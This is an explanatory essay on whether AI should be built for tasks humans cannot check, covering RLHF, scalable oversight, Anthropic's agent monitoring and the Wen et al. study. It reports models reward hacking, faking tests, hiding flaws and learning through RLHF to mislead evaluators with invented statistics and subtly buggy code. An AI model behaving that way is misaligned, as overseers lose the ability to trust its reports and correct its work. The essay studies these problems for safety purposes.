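# Should AI be built for tasks that humans cannot check?

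## The question and why it arises

AI safety researchers disagree about whether people should give AI systems work that no person can judge. Some would train and use AI only for tasks on which people can tell good results from bad ones. Others reply that this would exclude the work most worth giving to AI, including much of the research that might make AI safe. The usual example in this dispute is an AI that runs a company.

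Suppose a board of directors appoints an AI system as chief executive. The system sets prices, negotiates with suppliers, moves money between divisions and decides which products to drop. It makes thousands of such decisions a day, using more information than any director could read in a year. Then it closes a profitable factory. When the directors ask why, it gives a fluent, plausible explanation, but none of them can tell whether the explanation is true or whether the decision was good. They can watch the accounts, but these arrive months later and mix the effects of thousands of choices with luck. The system could also improve the accounts by means the directors would forbid if they knew, such as putting off maintenance or misleading a regulator. Boards face a milder version of this problem with human executives, whose motives and limits they roughly understand and whose work a rival or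 a former colleague can assess.

### How developers train AI, and where checking comes in

Developers build a system such as ChatGPT or Claude in stages. They begin with a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This model can produce confident nonsense as easily as sound code, because its training text contained plenty of both. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. What the model learns at this stage depends heavily on where the scores come from.

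Some of the scores used to train AI models come from human ratings. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. No workforce could read every answer a model produces in training, so developers usually train a second model on those judgements to predict which answer a person would prefer, and they use its prediction as the score. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits work that has no single right answer, such as summarising an article, because developers can use the raters' choices instead of having to define a good summary.

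Other scores come from automatic tests. A program runs the model's code and counts how many tests it passes, or compares the model's answer to a math problem with the known answer. The alignment researcher Jan Leike observed in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that nobody has to understand the winning strategy in a chess game to see who won. Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares its models by giving each new one a program that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The same kind of score can also be used to train models, and nobody has to read the code to award it.

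Neither method works well for the AI chief executive. Directors could rate its decisions, but their ratings would measure how convincing the decisions looked. Profit is a kind of automatic score, but it is slow and noisy, and the system has many ways to raise it.

People check an AI system's work both in training and in use. In training, the overseer (the person or group who judges the system's work) supplies the signal from which the system learns. In use, the overseer decides whether to accept the work, as when an engineer reads a change to a program before accepting it or a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis before acting on it. A lapse in use lets through one piece of bad work, but a consistent mistake in training is worse because it teaches the system to produce the kind of bad work that the overseer approves. The same overseer, or someone with the same blind spot, then checks that work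 in use. For example, if raters tend to prefer a confident tone, the system learns to write confidently, and later readers will find confident advice hardest to doubt.

Leike illustrated the problem with a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can attempt rises as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He predicted that RLHF would start failing around when AI passed the human level of evaluation. His example was a model that writes an entire code base full of subtle bugs, which people are bad at finding even in one another's code. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes a statement that Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote later in 2023, when they led a team at OpenAI working on the control of very capable systems, saying that people would be unable to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves.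 Leike has since moved to Anthropic, and in January 2026 he still described the field as working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman.

### Reward hacking, misalignment and scalable oversight

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what people intended it to measure. A model that has to make a failing test pass can repair the program or tamper with the test, and a careless scoring system gives both the same mark. Transformer reports that researchers have observed reward hacking in leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists incomplete implementations and faked tests as forms of reward hacking. When humans rate the work, reward hacking can also take a form that is harder to notice. Ryan Greenblatt, chief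 scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to keep silent about flaws in their own work, since admitting them would lower their scores.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intend. The term describes a system's aims, not its ability or whether those aims are good. A perfectly aligned system may still be too incompetent to succeed, and a system that faithfully helps a fraudster run a phishing campaign is aligned with its user. Reward hacking can occur without any broader misalignment, as when a model exploits a badly written test, though there is some evidence that reward hacking leads to worse behaviour. A misaligned system may also show no visible reward hacking. For example, an AI chief executive with aims of its own might do excellent work as long as the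 directors could follow what it was doing.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let overseers judge work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from AI. In Leike's example, a second model identifies a line of code and describes the input that will break it, so the engineer only has to confirm the bug, which is much easier than finding it. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions of the underlying problem. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Oversight can therefore fail because there is too much work to review or because the overseer lacks the skills to judge it.

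### The two arguments

Roughly, a task is checkable when an overseer's acceptance of an output is good evidence that the output is good. A task limit is the proposal to train and use AI only for checkable tasks. The argument for it has four premises.

1. Training reinforces whatever the overseer rewards. On tasks the overseer cannot judge, it therefore reinforces work that looks good, whether or not it is.
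2. On those same tasks the overseer cannot stop bad work before someone acts on it, and the harm may be grave.
3. AI assistants do not solve the problem, because somebody would first have to show that the assistants are trustworthy.
4. People can obtain much of what they want from AI on checkable tasks, and could come to agree to leave the rest alone.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a short online post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, that developers should concentrate on making AI reliable at work people can competently judge. He wrote that nobody should be aiming to build AI chief executives.

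The opposing argument needs only three.

1. Some uncheckable tasks are too valuable to give up, above all alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and defence against other AI systems.
2. The danger lies in what a system is able to do. A misaligned system with the competence to run a company is dangerous even if its owners only have it answering letters.
3. If careful developers refrain from using AI for such tasks, less careful ones will go ahead.

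On this view, developers should learn to do uncheckable work safely, either by extending what people can check or by finding other grounds for trust. If the world needs a limit, it should be a capability limit, which bars developers from building systems above some level of ability, whatever the systems are used for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued for the second premise in his reply to Krueger.

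### How much of their own work AI companies give to AI

No company has an AI chief executive of the kind described above. But the companies that build AI now use it for most of their programming and a growing part of their research, and their staff are struggling to read what it produces. Anthropic has published the most detail, and nearly all the figures are its own.

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The count covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The company's October prospectus for its stock-market listing put Claude's share of code contributions in September above 90%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the prospectus did not define "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más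 del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic also acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics. The company sells a programming tool, so the figure also serves as advertising.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Elsewhere the share has been much lower. Microsoft's chief executive put it at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* put AI's share of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, at about 29% (both cited in Fortune, 2026). These lower figures are old for this field, and the gap may have narrowed.

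The amount of checking needed depends on how much code there is, as well as on Claude's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that the company put the average daily volume per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level for the three months to the end of September. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. That caveat does little to reduce the work of review, since a mediocre line takes as long to read as a good one.

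In June, Anthropic wrote that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development". In the same essay, it said that human code review had already been a bottleneck at the company. Claude now automatically reviews proposed changes before they are merged. Some of the evidence that Claude's work is good also comes from Claude. Anthropic reports a 76% success rate for Claude on the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, with another copy of Claude judging which sessions had succeeded.

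A later Anthropic study of its own workforce gives figures for the same strain. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools, spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Astera's *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%* reported that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half the working week.

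For research, as distinct from programming, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. The term comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked fully autonomously. It based the measurement on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can satisfy the definition of "leads" by approving work they do not understand.

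Anthropic also disclosed how it oversees its agents, about 30,000 of which were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor screens every action before it takes effect. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for additional review, and about 50 of those reach a human. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam described a similar shift away from direct reading, writing in a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues that he barely looks at raw code any more. One researcher's remark is weak evidence about the company as a whole, but it is consistent with Anthropic's figures.

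METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has done the only substantial outside check on how much difference all this makes. It worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reported two large reservations. Anthropic had the right to redact the study and removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful to its conclusions. METR's index also consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress on work that is hard to check is hard to measure.

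Most of these figures concern volume. They are evidence that Anthropic's engineers increasingly lack the time to study Claude's code, not that they would fail to understand it if they did. Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce more than humans can oversee long before its output becomes too difficult for them to follow. If they are right, a company can end up like the baffled board even though a patient expert could still follow each decision.

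Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive generations of leading models by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, as UA.News reported in *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. The company is considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in control of that work. The statement is an expectation in a document for investors, not yet a commitment, but it comes close to a task limit on building the next AI.

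## What it means that a task cannot be checked

A person can oversee work without understanding it, or the reverse. Anthropic's prospectus put human oversight and human understanding side by side, and people who argue about uncheckable work often treat them as one thing. Doing a task, understanding the solution, checking the result, and checking how the worker reached it are four separate abilities.

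### Doing, understanding and checking

Someone who would never finish a hard Sudoku can confirm a completed grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Wei gives this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, along with that of a website like Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write the site's code, but a visitor who can neither write nor read code can quickly find out whether the site works.

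People often understand work they cannot check. A director can follow every sentence of a plan to enter a new market and still not know whether the plan will succeed.

Even in mathematics, checking that a result is true is separate from checking how someone reached it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level theorem, which states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty argument that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. They then asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. The computer check established that the theorem was true, but anyone who took it as a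 check of the original argument would have accepted a faulty argument.

Whether this matters depends on what the overseer wants. If she only needs to know that the theorem is true, she can ignore how the AI proved it. The directors of the company with the AI chief executive need to know about its methods too, because they care how it earned the profits as well as how much it earned.

### A working definition

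A task is checkable, in the sense used here, when the overseer's acceptance of an output is good evidence that the output is good, at a cost the overseer can bear and before harm is done. The part about evidence has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a share *g* of the system's outputs is good. The overseer accepts good outputs at a rate *a* and bad ones at a rate *b*, the false acceptance rate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an accepted output is good is

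$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ga}{ga + (1-g)b}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of all outputs that are both good and accepted. The bottom adds the share that are bad but accepted by the overseer. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula, with *a* fixed at 0.95.

| False acceptance rate *b* | P(good given accepted) if *g* = 0.9 | P(good given accepted) if *g* = 0.5 |
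|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.934 | 0.613 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When nine outputs in ten are good, about one in 170 of the outputs a strict overseer accepts is bad. For the lax overseer in the middle row, it is about one in 15. In the bottom row the overseer accepts good and bad work equally often, so an accepted output is no more likely to be good than one picked at random.

The bottom row also shows how a useless check can look successful. Nine in ten accepted outputs turn out well, but only because nine in ten outputs were good before the check. The ratio *a*/*b* measures the check's strength, and it falls from 19 in the top row to 1 in the bottom row. A company that reports few problems with the work it accepted has therefore shown that its AI is usually good, but not that its reviewers would notice if it weren't.

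The formula does not specify how high the probability has to be. A one-in-15 chance of error is tolerable in a restaurant recommendation but not in a drug dose.

The value of *b* also depends on which errors the system makes. Suppose a system produces 10 bad outputs in every 100 and the overseer catches 6 of them, so *b* is 0.4. The developers train the system on her verdicts until it stops making those 6 mistakes. It now produces only 4 bad outputs in 100, but she accepts all 4, so *b* has risen to 1 even though the system has improved. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that when developers train AI to produce research that humans approve, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

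Measuring *b* requires knowing by other means which outputs are bad, which is hard for the same reason that the task is hard to check. A developer can plant errors and count how many the reviewers find, but planted errors resemble the mistakes people think of. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a mistake people might not think of. An AI agent writing a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim) might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would tip off the model taking the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not look for it.

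### Why checking fails

The simplest obstacle is volume. A reviewer who could judge any single output may have time for only one in twenty. If she catches every fault in what she reads and accepts the rest unread, her false acceptance rate is still 0.95. More reviewers or less output would solve this problem.

Missing expertise is harder to fix. In February 2026 OpenAI tested an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level math problems. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A company can hire a number theorist to judge number theory, though it first has to recognise a good one. It cannot hire an expert to judge an AI system's work if that work uses concepts no person has mastered.

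Sometimes the overseer is competent and has time, but the evidence arrives too late. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is the central difficulty in testing whether a very capable AI is aligned. Developers cannot safely put the system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to judge from safer tests whose relevance is uncertain. Even when evidence does arrive, it may not show whether a particular task was done correctly. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example in the discussion of his *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). An expensive product works only if each of 100 workers does their part correctly. After it launches and fails, the worker who built one connector still does not know whether he did his job, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself.

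Experts may also have the evidence and still disagree about what it means. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* recalls the 2021 argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent writer on AI risk, over how suddenly AI would become powerful. Both made reasonable points, and many readers could not tell who was right. An AI system could leave its overseers in the same position on any contested question. Experts can even agree and be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea.

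Unlike the question of whether the aether existed, some questions of value may have no correct answer, or none that people can agree on. One example is how many jobs a town should give up for cleaner air. If an AI system recommends a figure, people who disagree about the values will disagree about whether the output was good, so they will have no agreed *g* or *b* to use in the formula. The overseer can still check something narrower, such as whether the recommendation is legal or follows the priorities the town council voted for.

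Researchers often sort tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones, a distinction that does not line up with these obstacles. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, call a task crisp if it has clear criteria of success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and competent judges may disagree about it. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to check. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people can very reliably tell whether a photograph contains one. Crisp tasks can also be very hard to check if the work is long, as with a 1,000-page proof.

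For Bowkis and colleagues, the troublesome tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of bad outputs, and an output must pass all three. If their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% of bad outputs get through. If their mistakes are systematic, so that all three miss the same outputs, 30% get through, and adding more reviewers with the same flaw would not help.

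Many jobs combine both kinds of task. In automated red teaming, AI agents try to provoke another model into misbehaving. Counting the successes seems simple, but the count depends on someone's judgements about which misbehaviour to look for, how realistic to make the test and how to read an ambiguous response. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes a similar distinction within alignment research. It is more optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods than about automating conceptual work, and it proposes using the first kind of work to help with the second.

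### Whether judging work is easier than doing it

Much of the hope for overseeing capable AI depends on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and confirming that it is right. For example, factoring 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 attempts, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the factors is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

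The size of the gap depends on what the overseer has to confirm. To confirm by trial division that 8,053 is prime, she has to try all 24 primes up to 89, because one failed division doesn't show that the others will fail. (Faster tests for primes exist, but discovering them took real mathematics.) Similarly, an engineer reviewing software can quickly confirm a bug that an AI assistant points out, as in Leike's example, but the claim that a program has no bugs covers every possible input.

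In some cases, checking work is harder than producing it. Anyone can write a program that is certain to stop, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking is harder because a reviewer has to judge whatever code they are given, while programmers can limit their own code to what they understand.

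A simple defence for a reviewer is to reject anything she cannot follow. Suppose this lowers the share of good work she accepts from 0.95 to 0.5, but brings her false acceptance rate down to 0.02. If nine in ten outputs are good, the probability that an accepted output is good is then 0.996, slightly higher than for the strict overseer in the table. However, she rejects half of the good work, and she still accepts bad work that is easy to follow if she does not notice the error.

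Checking a task can be much easier than doing it and still take more time than the overseer has. If a result takes ten thousand hours to produce and five hundred to confirm, an overseer with only an afternoon cannot confirm it. She can, however, check some tasks that are no easier to check than to do, such as adding up a restaurant bill.

Wentworth doubts that the gap between doing work and checking it usually helps the person who hands the work over. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) led to a long argument with readers about people who commission work they could not do themselves. Jonathan Paulson objected that Wentworth's case proved far too much. He wrote that most white-collar jobs consist of outsourced thinking, and that this works because people can often be confident that a job is done correctly without being able to do it.

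Wentworth replied that successful outsourcing usually has another explanation. The client could have done the work herself, or nobody much minds whether it succeeds, or she is buying something standardised, such as a simple will. Other experts can tell to some extent when standardised work is done badly, even if the client cannot. Paulson answered that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone and no chief executive of Boeing could design a whole aircraft. Wentworth then narrowed his claim to say that the person in charge must be able to do each individual piece of the work, down to the level of standard parts. He guessed that Steve Jobs could, that Cook cannot, and that this is a major reason why Apple has produced nothing as important since. Apple's record is weak evidence for this because it has many other possible explanations.

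A commenter called DirectedEvolution made a better objection by separating the difficulty of building something from the difficulty of evaluating it. President Kennedy could commission a moon landing without understanding rockets, because people without expertise could see whether astronauts had landed and come home. On this account, a non-expert can commission almost anything if she can tell whether it succeeded, she can offer a credible reward, and somebody is able to do it. Louis XV had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but eighteenth-century medicine had no standard way to test whether a treatment worked. Wentworth largely accepted this argument and added that people can verify more work in a subject as they learn more about it. DirectedEvolution agreed that alignment research has no equivalent of watching the moon landing. By the end they disagreed mainly about how much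 alignment work people can already judge, and less about the general principle.

In another exchange, Simon Fischer argued that most software development relies on easy checking, since a client can click around and see whether a feature works. Wentworth gave the counterexample of his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid someone to build a program to track customers. The program was slow and buggy. Fischer replied that a person doesn't have to be a programmer to notice that. Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed, but said that telling competent developers from incompetent ones does require knowing how to code. His uncle's ability to check the program therefore did not help him get a better one.

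Wentworth's 2024 post extends the argument to ordinary shopping. He writes that if he researched any object in his house, he would usually find a fault that he had not noticed and would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults because buyers do not see them. One reader replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features, and that a buyer with little time only needs something that improves her life. Nobody in the discussion had counted how often products have hidden faults, and Wentworth said his view could be tested only through costly research into many different products.

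The two sides are partly measuring different things. The critics ask whether a buyer can confirm that a product does its main job, and Wentworth asks whether she can confirm everything about it that matters to her. A refrigerator's owner can easily tell whether it is cold, but not whether it was the best choice for her over ten years. The implications for AI depend on how bad the unnoticed faults can be. Wentworth's uncle loses some time if his app is slow, but a security hole in the same app could expose every customer's address. Wentworth expects mild failures to be more common than total ones, so his examples are much better evidence that hidden faults are widespread than that they are usually serious.

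Wentworth raises a further problem with security holes. Software engineers can in principle state exactly what a program should do and have a computer prove that the code does it. He observes that writing such a statement is often at least as much work as writing the program, and the client may not know what she wants clearly enough to write it. Mathematicians, by contrast, can often state a theorem in a few lines even when the proof runs to hundreds of pages.

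### Proofs that nobody understands

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They had reduced the problem to nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and used a computer to work through them, which took more than a thousand hours. No mathematician could repeat the calculation by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and see that it holds. He thought that accepting the four-colour theorem meant relying on something like an experiment. Paul Teller replied the following year that surveyability isn't part of what makes an argument a proof. In his view, people need it to check whether they have a proof, though they may develop other ways of checking.

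The theorem's history supports Teller, because it shows that human readers also accept faulty proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof that anyone in the field could read, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Around 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken later repaired it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a computer program could verify from beginning to end. By the definition above, the theorem's truth can now be checked, though still no one can hold the whole argument in mind.

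OpenAI has since produced the same situation on a larger scale. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a much smaller set published in August, included a Lean certificate for every argument.

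OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day and also revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Nobody could have refereed the whole collection in a day, so these numbers don't measure its error rate. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists the volume of manuscripts among the mathematicians' worries.

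Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collected differing expert opinions on the quality of the papers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that might be serious. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate *g*, the share of the model's work that is good before anyone reviews it.

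A mathematician can know that a theorem with a Lean proof is true without following the argument. She has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem and that the code contains no extra assumptions or gaps. This is much less work than following the argument, and a specialist can usually do it. But Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes that a formal proof does not establish that a result is new or that the question was important.

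Lean code that passes its check does not establish that the written paper is right either. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean code that came with it. At one step the paper derives a bound using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five, so the code proves a weaker claim by a somewhat different method. At another step both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code confirms the theorem but does not guarantee the written proof, which needs ordinary peer review. They do not say that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

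Bastounis and colleagues also use the theory of computation to argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into formal language is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. Particular mismatches can still be easy to confirm. They asked ChatGPT about a passage that already worried them, and in under four minutes it found the line where the paper has a four and the code has a five.

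In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private. Hindustan Times reported that a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Proving a theorem is about as clearly defined as a task can be, but outsiders have no way to check this proof until the committee finishes or someone produces a formal proof.

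### A port and a memo

Programmers have no equivalent of a short theorem statement for most software, but they come close when they port a program, or rewrite it in another programming language. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was originally written in Zig, and its port to Rust is a useful test of the definition. The old program shows what the new one should do, so the overseer of a port, unlike the overseer of new software, can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results without reading the code of either. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory-handling mistakes, except in code that the programmer has marked as unsafe.

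A port is largely checkable, even if an AI writes more code than anyone could read, because its outputs can be compared with those of the original program. But the comparison covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and an attacker will look for the others. It is also worth little if the system that writes the code can alter the tests. Even if the check is sound, maintainers who accept code that none of them understands may struggle to repair it when something breaks a year later.

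A strategy memo has no reference version to compare with. Suppose an AI system advises a company to open a factory in Poland. When the memo arrives, the directors can check its arithmetic and sources but not its central judgement. Six months later, they can compare any predictions it made about costs and sales with what happened. They still cannot see what would have happened without the factory, and luck affects the outcome. For illustration, say that good advice leads to success 70% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time, and that the directors initially saw a 50% chance that the advice was good. A success then raises that probability to only 58%.

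The delay matters differently in training and in use. A developer can wait six months, score a thousand old memos by their outcomes and train the next model on the scores. Much of the luck averages out over that many memos. The directors have to decide about the factory now, so the task is checkable for them only if they can begin with something they can close cheaply, such as a rented workshop, rather than commit the whole company at once. The six-month results may then still come before serious harm. For some memos, waiting does not help. The merits of a proposal for an alignment research programme may be no clearer after two years, because the experts who disagreed about it at the start still disagree and nothing has happened that would settle the matter.

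## The case for keeping AI to tasks people can check

Krueger, then an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, argued for limiting the tasks AI is built to do in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, published on 25 January 2023 and less than a page long. He proposed that developers make AI reliable at "simpler" behaviours that people feel they can competently judge, either unaided or with conventional tools. A spreadsheet would presumably count as a conventional tool, but an AI system trained to do highly interpretive work would not. He also hoped for broad agreement against building AI for anything more ambitious, such as running a company. In the discussion that followed, he said he wanted people to do less ambitious things properly, rather than attempt the most ambitious things they could and treat safety as a secondary objective.

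Limiting AI to simple tasks would still leave plenty of research to do. Krueger expected that all the human labour available would not be enough to make AI reliable even at these tasks, so developers would need systems that learn more from each human judgement, and probably new designs. He also saw a limited role for AI assistants, in which people could judge a system both with and without AI help, and developers would release it only if people judged it safe both times. Under that rule, a faulty assistant could wrongly block a system, but it could not get a system released that unaided people had rejected.

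Krueger did not set out his reasoning step by step, and two of the four premises in the argument for a task limit need to be more precise. Training on a flawed judge's verdicts rewards work that looks good, but it also removes the mistakes the judge notices, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones the judge misses. Those mistakes matter most when nobody can undo the harm they cause.

A developer could also break the limit by training a system only on checkable tasks and then putting it in charge of a company. The premise about training does not cover this case, because no flawed judge would have taught the system to mislead the directors. The directors still could not tell whether its decisions were good. The case against doing this depends on the risk of irreversible harm and on doubts about whether good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to running a company.

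### What AI learns from mistaken approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

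Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge work each model had produced before and after training, without telling them which version it came from. For the reading task, they hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

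For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on predicted ratings from people who had judged similar arguments, and another on predicted ratings from a public website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests before giving a verdict. The results of these tests matched the human evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators' verdicts matched one another.

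Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
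| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates would be comparable. In the top row, the evaluators were slightly better than chance at rejecting these wrong answers before training and worse than chance afterward. The strength of their check (the ratio *a*/*b*) fell from at most 2.4 to at most 1.5, the values it would have if they accepted every correct answer.

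The trained models' errors had become harder to catch, and the evaluators had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. One trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. The untrained models also invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and their arguments were often self-contradictory.

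The programs are direct evidence that mistakes concentrate where the judge can't detect them. The students often began by looking for familiar slips, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the model made fewer of these after training. Its faulty programs also became more tangled, so the students had to rely more on their own tests. A student typically wrote three to five tests. Faulty programs from the untrained model usually failed the first one, while those from the trained model could pass them all.

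When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward caused much of the damage. This matters because a better judge would help little if all training made wrong answers more persuasive.

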